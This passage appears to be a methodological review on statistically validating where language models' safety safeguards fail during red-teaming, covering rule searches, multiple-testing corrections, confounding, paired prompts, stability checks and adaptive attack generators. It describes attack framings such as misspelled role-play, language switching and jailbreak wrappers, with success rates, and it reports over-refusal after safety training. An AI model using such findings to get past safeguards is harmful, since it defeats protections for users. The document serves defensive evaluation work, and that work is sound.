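| Method | Result | Can it find unexpected regions? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature rules | Conditions such as "role-play and misspelled" | Only combinations of recorded features | Count failures on new prompts with those features |
| Clusters with descriptions | A sentence for each group | Yes, if the failures there are similar enough to form a group | Write new prompts from the sentence |
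| Probes | A predicted chance of failure for each prompt | Perhaps, but without saying what they are | Test on attack methods left out of training |
| Internal concepts with descriptions | A sentence linked to activity inside the model | Yes, among the concepts that the autoencoder has learned | Change the activity, then test new prompts |

Feature rules are the easiest to check because everyone can agree on which prompts they cover, at least when the features are simple, such as spelling or language. A generated sentence is just as readable but vaguer. Two people may disagree about whether a prompt "appeals to professional duty" and so calculate different failure rates for the same description. Probes are hard to read, and testers cannot use them on closed models.

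For most testers, clustering is therefore probably most useful for finding new features. Suppose a cluster of 12 failures in the invented data suggests that the model is weak on requests written as customer complaints. The tester defines what counts as a complaint, and a person or language model marks which of the 1,000 prompts are complaints without seeing the grader's labels. If 60 prompts are complaints and the 12 are the only failures among them, complaints have a failure rate of 20%, twice the average. The cluster alone would have suggested 100%, because it contains only failures. The tester can then add "complaint" to the features used by a tree or rule miner, but any rule that uses it still needs checking on new prompts.

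## How can a spurious rule be told from a real one?

Every new feature gives the search more chances to find a pattern that isn't there. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are 40 rules with one condition (each feature can be present or absent), 760 with two and 9,120 with three, for a total of 9,920. If none of the features is related to failure, and the tester checks each rule with a valid test that lets through 5% of meaningless rules, about 496 rules will pass.

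### Why the best rule looks too good

If a tester checks 1,000 meaningless rules that each cover 50 prompts, and 10% of all prompts fail, a typical rule will cover five failures, but about one in a thousand will cover 13 or more by chance. The best rule will therefore have a precision of about 26% and a lift of 2.6, or somewhat less if the rules overlap, as real ones do. If the tester then writes 50 new prompts that fit this rule, about five will fail.

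Real rules also tend to have lower failure rates on new prompts than in the sample where they were found, because a search favours rules whose failure counts happen to be high in that sample. The selected rule's precision overstates its true failure rate more when the search compares more rules or when each rule covers fewer prompts.

Testers usually guard against spurious rules by checking each rule on a holdout set of prompts kept out of the search. If the tester splits the invented data in half at random, the search half might contain 50 misspelled role-play prompts with 24 failures (48%), and the holdout half 50 with 21 failures (42%). The 42% is the fair estimate because those prompts did not influence the choice of rule, but it is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 56%.

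A holdout set works only if the tester tries few rules on it and uses it once. If all 496 chance rules are tested on it, about 25 will pass a second 5% test, or about 12 if the difference must also point in the same direction as before. A tester who adjusts a failed rule and retests it on the same holdout set has made that set part of the search.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly an unprotected search can do. The simplest search in the paper looked for groups on which ordinary classifiers performed poorly, in data on subjects such as income and credit, and ranked them only by how poor the performance was. Across five data sets and two standard performance measures, only 5 of the 50 top groups passed a significance test on separate data. In seven of those ten searches, the groups averaged fewer than 30 members, close to the minimum of 20.

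A version that favoured larger and more balanced groups did much better. On the largest data set, with almost 200,000 rows, 99 of its top 100 groups passed. On data sets with fewer than 2,500 rows to search, the test still discarded almost everything, and most red-teaming tests are about that size.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures how large a difference in failure rate chance alone can produce. The tester keeps each prompt's recorded result and shuffles the feature's yes-or-no labels across the prompts. This breaks any link between the feature and failure without changing how many prompts have the feature. The tester repeats the shuffle thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

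In the invented data, 12 of the 60 customer complaint prompts produced failures. When the labels are shuffled, those 60 prompts contain six failures on average. Counts at least as far from six as 12 is (12 or more, or zero) occur in about 1.3% of shuffles, so the p-value is 0.013. For the 100 misspelled role-play prompts, shuffling gives about ten failures and rarely more than 18, so the observed 45 would practically never happen by chance.

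### Correcting for many tests

A p-value of 0.013 is fairly good evidence for a rule that the tester had in mind from the start. It is weak evidence for the best of 20 rules. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows for this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing each with its own limit:

limit for rank r = q × r / L

L is the number of rules tested, and q is the share of false findings that the tester will accept, on average, among the rules kept. The tester finds the lowest-ranked rule that is within its limit, then keeps that rule and all those above it. Here are the top six of 20 rules, with q set at 0.10 and the last two rules made up for the example:

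| Rank | Rule | p-value | Limit | Kept? |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | Role-play and misspelled | <0.0001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | Role-play | <0.0001 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | Misspelled | <0.0001 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | Customer complaint | 0.013 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | Mentions a date | 0.031 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | Over 100 words | 0.048 | 0.030 | No |

The complaint rule passes because it ranks fourth. If it had been the tester's best rule, its limit would have been 0.005 and it would have failed. The limit is looser for a fourth rule because one false rule among four is a smaller problem than one false rule on its own.

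L must include every rule the search considered, not just the ones that looked interesting. If the tester had calculated these p-values on the data used to search all 9,920 rules, the limit at rank 4 would be 0.00004. Testing 20 rules on a holdout set instead reduces L to 20, which is the main statistical advantage of splitting the data.

Stricter methods limit the chance of even one false finding. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/L, the next with 0.05/(L − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. The complaint rule would fail because it would need a p-value below 0.003. It would also fail under Benjamini–Yekutieli, which Siegl and colleagues use because it remains valid however the rules overlap. With 20 rules, its limits are about 3.6 times stricter than those in the table.

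Some testers propose rules one after another and never have a complete list to rank. For this case, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses SAFFRON, a method that sets a fixed allowance for errors at the start and assigns part of it to each new hypothesis.

### Decoy features

Repantis and colleagues built a procedure called JANUS that replaces p-values with a direct comparison between real features and fake ones. It works like this:

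1. **Fix the features.** The tester writes down a list of L yes-or-no features before looking at the errors.
2. **Split the data.** One part is for the search and the other is the holdout set.
3. **Make decoys.** The program picks a feature at random, shuffles its labels across the search examples and stores the result as a decoy. It repeats this until it has K decoys.
4. **Choose a threshold.** For each feature and decoy, the program calculates the rate difference between examples with and without it. It then looks for the smallest difference that few decoys reach.
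5. **Check the survivors.** JANUS confirms a feature if the holdout difference points the same way and is at least 10 percentage points, with enough examples in both groups.

The threshold in step 4 depends on an estimate of how many of the selected features are false:

estimated false share = (L / K) × D / R

D is the number of decoys whose difference, ignoring its direction, is at least as large as the threshold. R is the number of real features that reach the threshold, or 1 if none do. Suppose there are ten real features and 200 decoys, and that six of the features and 12 of the decoys reach a threshold of 25 points. Six per cent of the decoys passed, so about 0.6 of the ten features would pass by chance, which is 10% of the six that passed. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this share is 10% or less.

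Repantis and colleagues ran JANUS on three sets of answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. All three concern wrong answers, not refusals. The first set came from the table-lookup test, where the researchers had built in a weakness. The other two came from public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, where nobody knows the true patterns.

| | Table lookup | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
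| Wrong answers | 58 | 66 | 59 |
| Features tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Confirmed patterns | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| False report if nothing is real, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| False report if nothing is real, Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Difference detected about 80% of the time | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

A confirmed rule can contain a condition that doesn't belong in it. Five of the six confirmed patterns involve long chains of lookups, and the researchers treat them as one weakness. One of the five is "long chain and flat formatting", where the tables appear as running text. JANUS confirmed this combination as a pattern of higher error, and questions with both features had an error rate of 57.5%, compared with 29.2% for all other questions. But the rate for all long-chain questions was 65%, so those without flat formatting must have failed 72.5% of the time.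 Among long-chain questions, flat formatting therefore went with fewer errors.

The sixth pattern was a lower error rate when the needed rows came near the ends of the tables (22.5% against 50%).

SliceLine, the rule search described earlier, still produced groups that looked weak on the two benchmarks, with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue and 93% on LongBench v2. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 features showed an error-rate difference of at least 10 points in the search half. Only one of the 20, which marked questions whose text was dense with names, passed an uncorrected 5% test. Its p-value was 0.008, or 0.28 after multiplying by the 34 features tested. The error rate on these questions was 36 points lower than on other questions in the search half and 5 points lower in the holdout half.

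### False reports and missed patterns

To measure the false-report rates in the table, the researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times for each audit, so any pattern JANUS found had to be false. In tests the size of the LongBench audit, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check.

The number of decoys explains much of the gap. If 41 features and 100 decoys are all equally meaningless, the largest of the 141 differences belongs to a real feature about 29% of the time. No decoy reaches that difference, so the estimated false share is zero and the feature advances to the holdout check. The measured rate at this stage was lower, at 23%, probably because some features overlap or tie. Increasing the decoys from 100 to 1,000 lowered the false confirmation rate from 8.4% to 3.7%, still above the rate for Benjamini–Hochberg.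 For simple yes-or-no features, where exact p-values are easy to calculate, there seems to be little reason to prefer decoys. On the real data, Benjamini–Hochberg at the same 10% level selected the same six patterns and also found nothing on the benchmarks.

The opposite error is to miss a real pattern, and the chance of detecting one is called the power of the test. To measure it, Repantis and colleagues simulated data with one real pattern, present in half the examples, and an error rate of 40% in the other half. When the pattern raised the error rate by 15 points, JANUS confirmed it in only 4% to 10% of simulations. Power reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 to 47 points. Many weaknesses that a developer would want to fix are smaller than that, so the lack of confirmed patterns on MuSiQue and LongBench v2 is very little evidence about whether the model's errors there follow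 a pattern.

An unconfirmed rule may therefore still be real. Suppose the true failure rate is 20% for customer complaints and 9.4% for other prompts. Half the complaints, or 30, go into the holdout set. Even if the rule survived the search half, the measured difference in the holdout set would reach JANUS's 10-point minimum only about 53% of the time.

The smallest difference a test can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. It is usually more efficient to write new prompts where they are needed. With 200 new complaints and 200 new prompts of other kinds, a 5% test would detect the difference about 86% of the time. When a rule fails its check, the tester should report the confidence interval of the difference. An interval from −2 to +3 points is good evidence that the feature hardly matters, while one from −10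 to +30 is too wide to show whether it does.

### Real differences with the wrong cause

A difference can be real, turn up in every new sample and still have nothing to do with the feature in the rule. Role-play prompts, for example, may fail more often because they carry different requests. Suppose the tester of the invented data had also recorded the type of harm, and that all the prompts were about either misinformation or weapons:

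| Type of harm | Role-play | Failure rate | No role-play | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misinformation | 63 of 150 | 42% | 21 of 50 | 42% |
| Weapons | 3 of 150 | 2% | 13 of 650 | 2% |
| Total | 66 of 300 | 22% | 34 of 700 | 4.9% |

The totals are the same as before, and role-play still appears to multiply the failure rate by more than four. Within each type of harm, though, role-play makes no difference. The apparent effect is due to confounding, because misinformation is the type of harm the model handles badly, and half the role-play prompts are about misinformation, compared with 7% of the others.

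Even the strongest rule could be a product of the prompts' topic. If all 100 misspelled role-play prompts were about misinformation, their 45% failure rate would have to be compared with the 39% rate for the other 100 misinformation prompts, and a six-point gap could easily be chance.

None of the checks described so far would catch this. The rule "role-play" would pass a holdout check, a permutation test and JANUS, because role-play prompts written in the same way would keep failing more often. A rule that comes from a grader's errors on role-play would pass them too. Someone could still use the rule to predict failures on similar prompts, but a developer who trained the model to be more careful with role-play would not be fixing the cause of the failures.

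Automated generators make confounding likely because an instruction about style can also change the content. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that varying the instructions for automated red-teaming changed both the attacks the generator wrote and the harms found.

If the tester has recorded the confounding feature, they can calculate the difference separately for each type of harm, and shuffle labels in a permutation test only among prompts of the same type. A balanced plan like ASTRAL's prevents the problem, at least for the features in the plan.

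Pooling can also hide an effect. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be fairer on one attribute made it less fair on others. The pooled results across all contexts showed no sign of this, but in ambiguous contexts alone, fairness worsened significantly for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

### Paired prompts

Testers can write each request in two versions that differ only in the feature under test. This avoids the impossible task of recording every other feature that might matter.

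For the invented rule, the tester could take 100 harmful requests and send each one plainly and as misspelled role-play. The result might look like this:

| | Misspelled role-play fails | Misspelled role-play does not fail |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Plain version fails** | 3 | 2 |
| **Plain version does not fail** | 42 | 53 |

The failure rates are 45% and 5%, and the type of harm cannot explain the gap because both versions carry the same request. The significance test uses only the 44 requests where the two versions gave different results. If the wording had no effect, each version would account for about half of these failures, and a split of 42 to 2 would be almost impossible. To show that the combination matters, the tester would need two further versions of each request, one with only role-play and one with only misspellings.

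In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied this design to refusals. They divided each harmful request into what the user wants done ("write a script") and the harmful content (such as exploiting a software flaw), and wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish. This gave nine versions of each of the 190 requests. They mainly compared translating only the first part with translating only the second.

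Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on 14 of 188 requests depended on which part was in Spanish. It refused 12 only when the first part was in Spanish, and 2 only when the harmful content was. The refusal rates differ by 5.3 percentage points (p = 0.013). Two other comparisons, one on the same model and one on a DeepSeek model, also showed differences of about 5.3 points.

Zhou and colleagues had planned six tests, and Holm's correction raised all three p-values to 0.065, just above the usual cutoff. Benjamini–Hochberg, applied to all 46 tests in the run, kept both Spanish differences. Whether a difference counts as significant can therefore depend on whether the tester is more concerned about false positives or about missing real differences. A larger difference of 13.7 points on Mistral Small 4, with a split of 28 to 2, survived Holm's correction across 12 tests. The researchers call this finding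 exploratory because they added the model after seeing the first results.

Changing one feature of a prompt often changes another. When translated into Chinese, the harmful content averaged 14.3 characters and the first part 6.1, so the two versions also differ in how much of the prompt is translated. Rewriting can also change a request's intent, and an automated check rejected 270 of Zhou and colleagues' 3,355 prompts for this reason.

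In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) used pairs to test models' choice of actions rather than refusal. They gave 12 models 351 multiple-choice scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except for an update at the end that made the previously safe action harmful. For instance, waiting is the cautious response to a busy background process, but not once the process turns out to be encrypting the company's files. When a model first chose the safe action, they measured how often it stuck with that action after the update.

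The models stuck with it 32.4% of the time on average, compared with 15.1% on everyday commonsense questions with similar updates. The average gap was 17.4 points, calculated from unrounded rates. All 12 models had a positive gap, ranging from 0.8 points for Qwen3-32B to 55.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. If each model's gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would have the same sign in 2 of 4,096 cases, which gives the reported p-value of 0.0005.

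The first of these figures is convincing because the questions are paired, so whether a model changes its answer shows how it responds to the update. Human reviewers judged that the update had the intended effect in 94.3% of 88 sampled items. The evidence for the gap between safety and commonsense is weaker because it compares different questions. When Choi and Kwon matched 73 safety scenarios with others of similar form and length, the gap on four models was 11.9 points, but the matched scenarios may still have differed in how much was at stake.

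Two prompts that differ by a single sentence can still differ in more than one feature. The update changed the facts, but it also introduced a claim that a model could treat as unreliable. Across seven models, describing the update as unverified raised the average rate of sticking with the old action from 25.0% to 44.4%, so some of the apparent rigidity may come from models treating the update as unreliable.

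A control edit helps show whether a particular feature changes a model's behaviour or whether any edit would. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word linked to refusal with a less alarming synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models. Some drop was likely even without an edit, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it the next time. But replacing an unimportant word in the same way changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points, so neither chance nor the act of editing can explain most of the larger drops. A test of misspelled role-play could use a similar control, such as rewriting the request in different but correctly spelled words.

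Pairs can also start from a known failure. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, took long conversations that had ended in an unsafe response, replaced one of the user's messages or phrases with neutral text, and ran the conversation again. They counted a passage as strong evidence if replacing it lowered the harm score by at least 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also kept neutral passages whose replacement changed little, as negative controls.

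### Related prompts belong on one side of the split

Paired prompts and paraphrases are near-duplicates, so the holdout check can confirm a spurious rule. Suppose that the 1,000 prompts are ten versions each of 100 requests (the seeds), and that the model complies with one seed in any wording. All ten versions of that seed mention a pirate, and no other prompt does. If the tester splits the prompts at random, about five of the ten will land in each half. The search finds the rule "pirate" with a precision of 100%, and the pirate prompts in the holdout set all fail too. But all this evidence comes from a single request, and the mention of a pirate may not be what causes the failures.

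If the tester instead splits the seeds, all ten versions end up on the same side of the split. The search may still find the rule, but then the holdout set contains no pirates and cannot confirm it.

Near-duplicates also make a test smaller than it looks. With m versions of each seed and a correlation ρ between their results, n prompts provide about as much information as this number of unrelated ones:

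n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ten versions of each seed and a correlation of 0.5 between them, 1,000 prompts carry as much information as about 182 independent ones. An ordinary permutation test treats all 1,000 as independent, so its p-values are too small. The tester should shuffle labels between whole seeds for a feature that belongs to the seed, such as the type of harm, and among the versions of each seed for a feature that varies within it, such as spelling.

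Several recent projects split their data by group. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, trained safety classifiers on 563,216 responses to only 9,968 source prompts, which they had sent to as many as 16 models using several attack techniques. They kept all responses to the same question together, since a classifier could otherwise memorise the questions instead of learning to judge the answers. *Not Safe for All* (2026), which tests image generators, keeps each prompt with its five dialect paraphrases. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) splits by "trap family", a set of variants that share the same core, and Subramanian and colleagues keep paired conversations and related scenarios together.

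Prompts from the same collection can be related even when they come from different seeds, because they share a format and a style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this affects classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using data from 18 collections. With an ordinary random split, a classifier based on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996, where 1 is perfect. When Fomin held out one whole collection at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.165.

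This happened largely because the classifiers had learned to recognise the collections. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential internal features depended on particular collections being in the training data. Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the source was often enough to get the label right. But the gap was also large, at 12.5 points, among collections with a real mixture of both.

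The size of the drop may be different for failure rules, but a rule search can use the same shortcut. If most of the successful prompts come from one collection, any habit of its writers, such as opening with a greeting, can become a high-precision rule. A tester with prompts from five collections can search four, check the rules on the fifth, and repeat until each collection has been held out once.

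## Do the rules stay the same when data, wording or model change?

A rule can pass a holdout check and still disappear when the tester repeats the search on slightly different data. This can happen even when the rule isn't a chance finding, because several rules can describe the same region about equally well, and small changes in the data then determine which one the search reports.

### Two rules for one region

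Role-play prompts tend to be long because they have to set a scene. Suppose the tester of the invented data also records whether each prompt has more than 50 words, and 300 prompts do:

| Features of the prompt | Prompts | Failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Role-play and long | 270 | 62 |
| Role-play and short | 30 | 4 |
| Long, no role-play | 30 | 3 |
| Short, no role-play | 670 | 31 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

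There are 66 failures among role-play prompts and 65 among long prompts. Splitting on role-play lowers the Gini impurity by 0.0123, compared with 0.0117 for length, so the tree still splits on role-play first.

Then a person rereads some of the responses and changes two labels. One recorded failure, on a short, misspelled role-play prompt, was a false alarm. The grader also missed a failure on a long, misspelled prompt without role-play. Role-play now has 65 failures and length has 66, so the tree splits on length first. Every rule in a tree includes the first split, so all three rules change:

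| First tree | Failures | Second tree | Failures |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Role-play and misspelled | 45 of 100 | Long and misspelled | 45 of 100 |
| Role-play, not misspelled | 21 of 200 | Long, not misspelled | 21 of 200 |
| No role-play | 34 of 700 | Short | 34 of 700 |

In real data the two columns would be similar, not identical. Suppose 90 of the 100 misspelled role-play prompts are also long. The two top rules then share 90 prompts, and each covers only ten that the other doesn't. Someone who compared only the text of the two trees might miss this overlap and conclude that one of them was wrong.

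The failure region is real, but the tester can't tell from this data whether role-play or length causes the failures, because only 20 misspelled prompts have one feature without the other. To find out, the tester needs new prompts, perhaps 100 short, misspelled role-play prompts and 100 long, misspelled prompts without role-play. If role-play is the cause, the model should fail on about 45% of the first group and about 5% of the second.

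### Why trees change so easily

Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a method unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the models it produces. Breiman listed neural networks and Classification and Regression Trees (CART), the standard algorithm for growing trees, as unstable. The experiments used linear regression, where the least stable method was choosing the best few variables and dropping the rest. Changing a single data point can alter that choice completely. Ridge regression, which keeps every variable and shrinks the coefficients, was stable. A tree also makes an all-or-nothing choice at every split, and each choice determines which prompts reach the later splits.

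Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, explain that instability is common when many different models predict almost equally well, because a slight change in the data leads the search to a different one. Statisticians call such a group of models a Rashomon set. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), the different trees perform equally well when the sample is large enough, but can vary a lot when it is small. A red-teaming test with 100 failures is a small sample in this sense.

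### How to measure stability

The usual method is the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new data by resampling the old:

1. **Draw a sample.** The tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back before drawing the next. A typical sample contains about 632 different prompts, some of them more than once. If the data contains several versions of each request, the tester draws whole requests.
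2. **Repeat the search** on this sample with the same settings.
3. **Do this a few hundred times.**
4. **Apply every rule to the original prompts** and record which ones it selects.
5. **Count how often each rule returns.**

Step 5 depends on what counts as the same rule. One answer is identical text. Another uses intersection over union, which compares the prompts that two rules select:

intersection over union = prompts that both rules select / prompts that at least one rule selects

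The overlap between two rules is 1 when they select the same prompts and 0 when they have none in common. For "role-play and misspelled" and "long and misspelled", it is 90/110, or 0.82. For "role-play and misspelled" and plain "role-play", it is only 100/300, or 0.33.

With the original labels, the tree would split first on role-play in about 65% of bootstrap samples and on length in about 35%. The exact rule "role-play and misspelled" therefore appears in only about 65% of samples. If the tester counts any rule with an overlap of at least 0.7, the region appears in nearly every sample. The tester can be confident in the region but not in the choice of "role-play" to describe it. If the repeated searches had produced rules that selected mostly different prompts, chance would be a more likely explanation.

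Some of the other measures that Bertsimas and Digalakis describe work badly for failure maps. One is the share of examples that two trees label the same way. Both trees above label every leaf "no failure", so they would agree on 100% of prompts, and so would almost any other tree grown on this data. Comparing the trees' size and depth would not distinguish them either. The measure that Bertsimas and Digalakis propose pairs up the paths of two trees and adds up the differences in their conditions. It rightly ignores the order of the conditions, but it would treat role-play and length as unrelated features, so it would not show that the two rules select nearly the same prompts.

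For numerical features, *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) measures stability by how often the tree chooses each feature and how much the cutoff varies when it does. If the tree keeps choosing length with cutoffs between 45 and 60 words, the exact number hardly matters, but if the cutoffs range from 20 to 200, the map shouldn't give a specific cutoff.

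A stable rule can still be wrong. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) gives the example of a tree with only one split, which may have the same split every time but will be inaccurate if fitting the data takes three levels. Resampling also can't remove grader errors.

### Steadier methods and what they cost

A random forest is more stable than a single tree because it averages many trees, each fitted to a different bootstrap sample. Breiman's version of this idea added random noise to the outcomes, refitted the model many times and averaged the results. Changing two labels barely affects such an average. A forest has no single set of rules that a person can read, but its estimates for individual prompts are useful for checking a tree's figures.

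Bertsimas and Digalakis looked for a single tree that would change less when new data arrived. Across six medical data sets, their method improved stability by an average of 38% on their own measure and reduced predictive power by 4.6%. That seems a good trade for a map of failures, because people will read the tree and compare it with later ones.

Stability selection also keeps the output short. The tester runs the search on many random halves of the data and keeps only the features or rules that appear in, say, 80% of the runs. This removes many chance findings, but when features overlap, the search can pick different ones in different runs. In the invented data, role-play would come first in roughly two thirds of the runs and length in the rest, so neither would reach 80% and the tester might discard a real region. The tester can avoid this by counting overlapping rules together.

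The tester can also list every tree that performs almost as well as the best one. For the invented data, the list would include both trees, and the tester would learn that length can replace role-play in the rule. With twenty features, the list may be too long to read, so the tester has to group the rules by the prompts they select. The map can then give one rule for each region and mention the alternatives, for example "misspelled role-play (nearly the same prompts as long and misspelled)".

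### Different wording of the prompts

Bootstrap samples reuse the same prompts, so they can't show whether a rule would survive a change of wording. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested this on a large scale. They took harmful English requests, replaced the harmful phrases with placeholders and translated the resulting templates. A language model wrote two paraphrases of each translation, and the placeholders were filled with up to five different sets of words. One set of prompts came from 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages, and the other from 500 requests in WildGuardMix, another public collection, in 44 languages. The target models always output their most likely next word, so differences between responses came from the prompts, not random sampling.

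The table shows the failure rates for the main translation and the paraphrases on four of the seven models.

| Target model | HarmBench, main | HarmBench, paraphrased | WildGuardMix, main | WildGuardMix, paraphrased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apertus-70B | 15.0% | 11.8% | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.9% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 3.6% |

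Paraphrasing raised the failure rate of all seven models on WildGuardMix but lowered it for six of the seven on HarmBench. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing a HarmBench request mostly restates one direct sentence, while paraphrasing a WildGuardMix prompt changes an elaborate framing. This would explain a small effect on HarmBench, but not why Apertus-70B's rate fell by three points. The safest reading is that the effect of paraphrasing depends on the prompts being paraphrased, so a tester who used only one collection could not have generalised the result to the other.

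Changing the words in a template's placeholders also affected whether a model answered unsafely. Templates that failed with some sets of words but not others accounted for 60% to 100% of all unsafe answers, depending on the model and collection. With one set of words per template, 14.4% of the WildGuardMix templates produced a failure on Apertus-70B, compared with 25.8% when all the sets were used. More attempts tend to turn up more failures, but these attempts differed mainly in the placeholder words.

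Models can also fail equally often on two versions of a prompt set but on different requests. Neuwinger and colleagues compared generic words in the placeholders with local ones, such as the name of a group from the country where people speak the language. With the rest of the wording fixed, the two versions caused failures about equally often. But the overlap between the requests that caused failures, measured by intersection over union, was only 0.40 to 0.45. If each version caused failures on 100 requests, roughly 60 would be the same. Some of this difference would probably appear between any two sets of words, local or not.

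The HarmBench set has over 170,000 translated prompts, but many of its subcategories of harm contain only one to five original requests. Intellectual property has only one, and Gemma-4-31B failed on 27.8% of the prompts made from it, which would be the most striking weakness on its map. In the WildGuardMix set, the same subcategory has three requests and Gemma's failure rate is 1.3%. A simple check is to leave out one request at a time and see whether the rule still holds.

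### A new version of the target model

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested two versions of Apertus-8B, a small open model. The table shows results on the HarmBench set. They measured over-refusal on harmless prompts made from the same templates.

| Language | Failures, old version | Failures, version 1.5 | Over-refusal, old version | Over-refusal, version 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average | 10.1% | 1.9% | 10.2% | 25.1% |
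| German | 7.7% | 0.1% | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| Chinese | 8.4% | 0.1% | 12.3% | 41.0% |
| Swahili | 17.8% | 8.4% | 3.6% | 14.1% |
| Hausa | 10.1% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Yoruba | 9.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 3.1% |

The new version is much safer on average, but it also refuses many more harmless requests. It is no safer in Hausa, where its over-refusal rate is zero, so whatever made it more cautious in other languages seems not to have affected its behaviour in Hausa. Its failure rate in Yoruba rose, but on the WildGuardMix requests it fell from 10.8% to 9.6%, so the increase may be specific to the HarmBench requests.

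The rule "written in Hausa" had a lift (its failure rate divided by the average) of 1.0 on the old version and 5.8 on the new one. A rule search would have ignored it on the old version but would rank it near the top on the new one. The lift rose because the average failure rate fell, while the model's behaviour in Hausa hardly changed. Testers should therefore compare failure rates between versions, not lifts or ranks.

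The same effect would appear in the invented data if a developer reduced the failure rate for misspelled role-play from 45% to 5% and changed nothing else. The overall rate would fall to 6%, which would raise the lift for correctly spelled role-play from 1.05 to 1.75. Correctly spelled role-play would then look like a new weakness, although the model's behaviour on it would not have changed.

Another weakness of Apertus-8B largely remained in version 1.5. When the researchers put requests with local names inside known jailbreaks, the old version failed on 31.8% and version 1.5 on 24.6%. Without the jailbreaks, the old version failed on 12.2% of such requests and version 1.5 on 1.8%. The two versions may differ in much more than their safety training, so these figures don't show which change caused which result.

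### Testing that follows the failures

Testers can also examine each version with a search guided by earlier failures. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes one such search, Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming, which is unrelated to the tree algorithm of the same name. One language model, the challenger, writes the prompts, and another grades the target's answers. The program first tries every risk category, then devotes much of its budget to those that have produced failures.

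To choose a category, the program often uses Thompson sampling. For a category with f failures in n tests, it draws a random number from this distribution:

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

The category with the highest draw gets the next test. If one category has six failures in ten tests and another has none in one test, the second gets the higher draw about 19% of the time, because one test is little evidence. If the second still has no failures after ten tests, that chance falls to about 0.2%. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found no failures, and 67% of the remaining 87 went to the two weakest categories.

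On three collections of test cases, this search found more failures than replaying stored prompts did, for every target with results for both. Zhang and colleagues note that rates from such a search don't measure how often failures happen in use. The rates are also hard to compare between versions. In one experiment with Kimi K2.6 as the only target, seven models took turns as challenger and as grader, and the measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. The choice of challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the choice of grader for 5.6%, with the rest due to particular pairings. If a developer upgrades the challenger and the target together, a higher failure rate may come entirely from the better challenger.

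Keeping the challenger and the grader the same is necessary but may not be enough, since each of the 49 combinations had only one run. Nobody knows how much the rate would vary if Zhang and colleagues repeated a run with the same three models. They show that within seven of the runs, the cumulative rate moved by at most 1.5 points between the 225th case and the 285th. But a cumulative rate moves slowly, and if the last 60 cases had failed 10 points more often than the first 225, it would still have risen by only about two points. A second run could follow different early failures and settle at another rate.

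A program that carries its counts over to a new version of the target model will keep testing the categories where the old version was weak, so it should start a new count for each version. The old failures are still useful as a separate set of prompts for checking whether known weaknesses have returned.

### What happens after a repair?

If a developer trains a model to refuse harmful, misspelled role-play requests, the weakness may disappear, or the model may fail more often on other kinds of requests. It may also start refusing harmless prompts that look similar.

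Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on multilingual refusals and harmless answers. The training requests were different from those in the tests. They then trained each model on pairs of its own responses, one better than the other. The table shows the results on the HarmBench set.

| Target model | Failures before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Over-refusal before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
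|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

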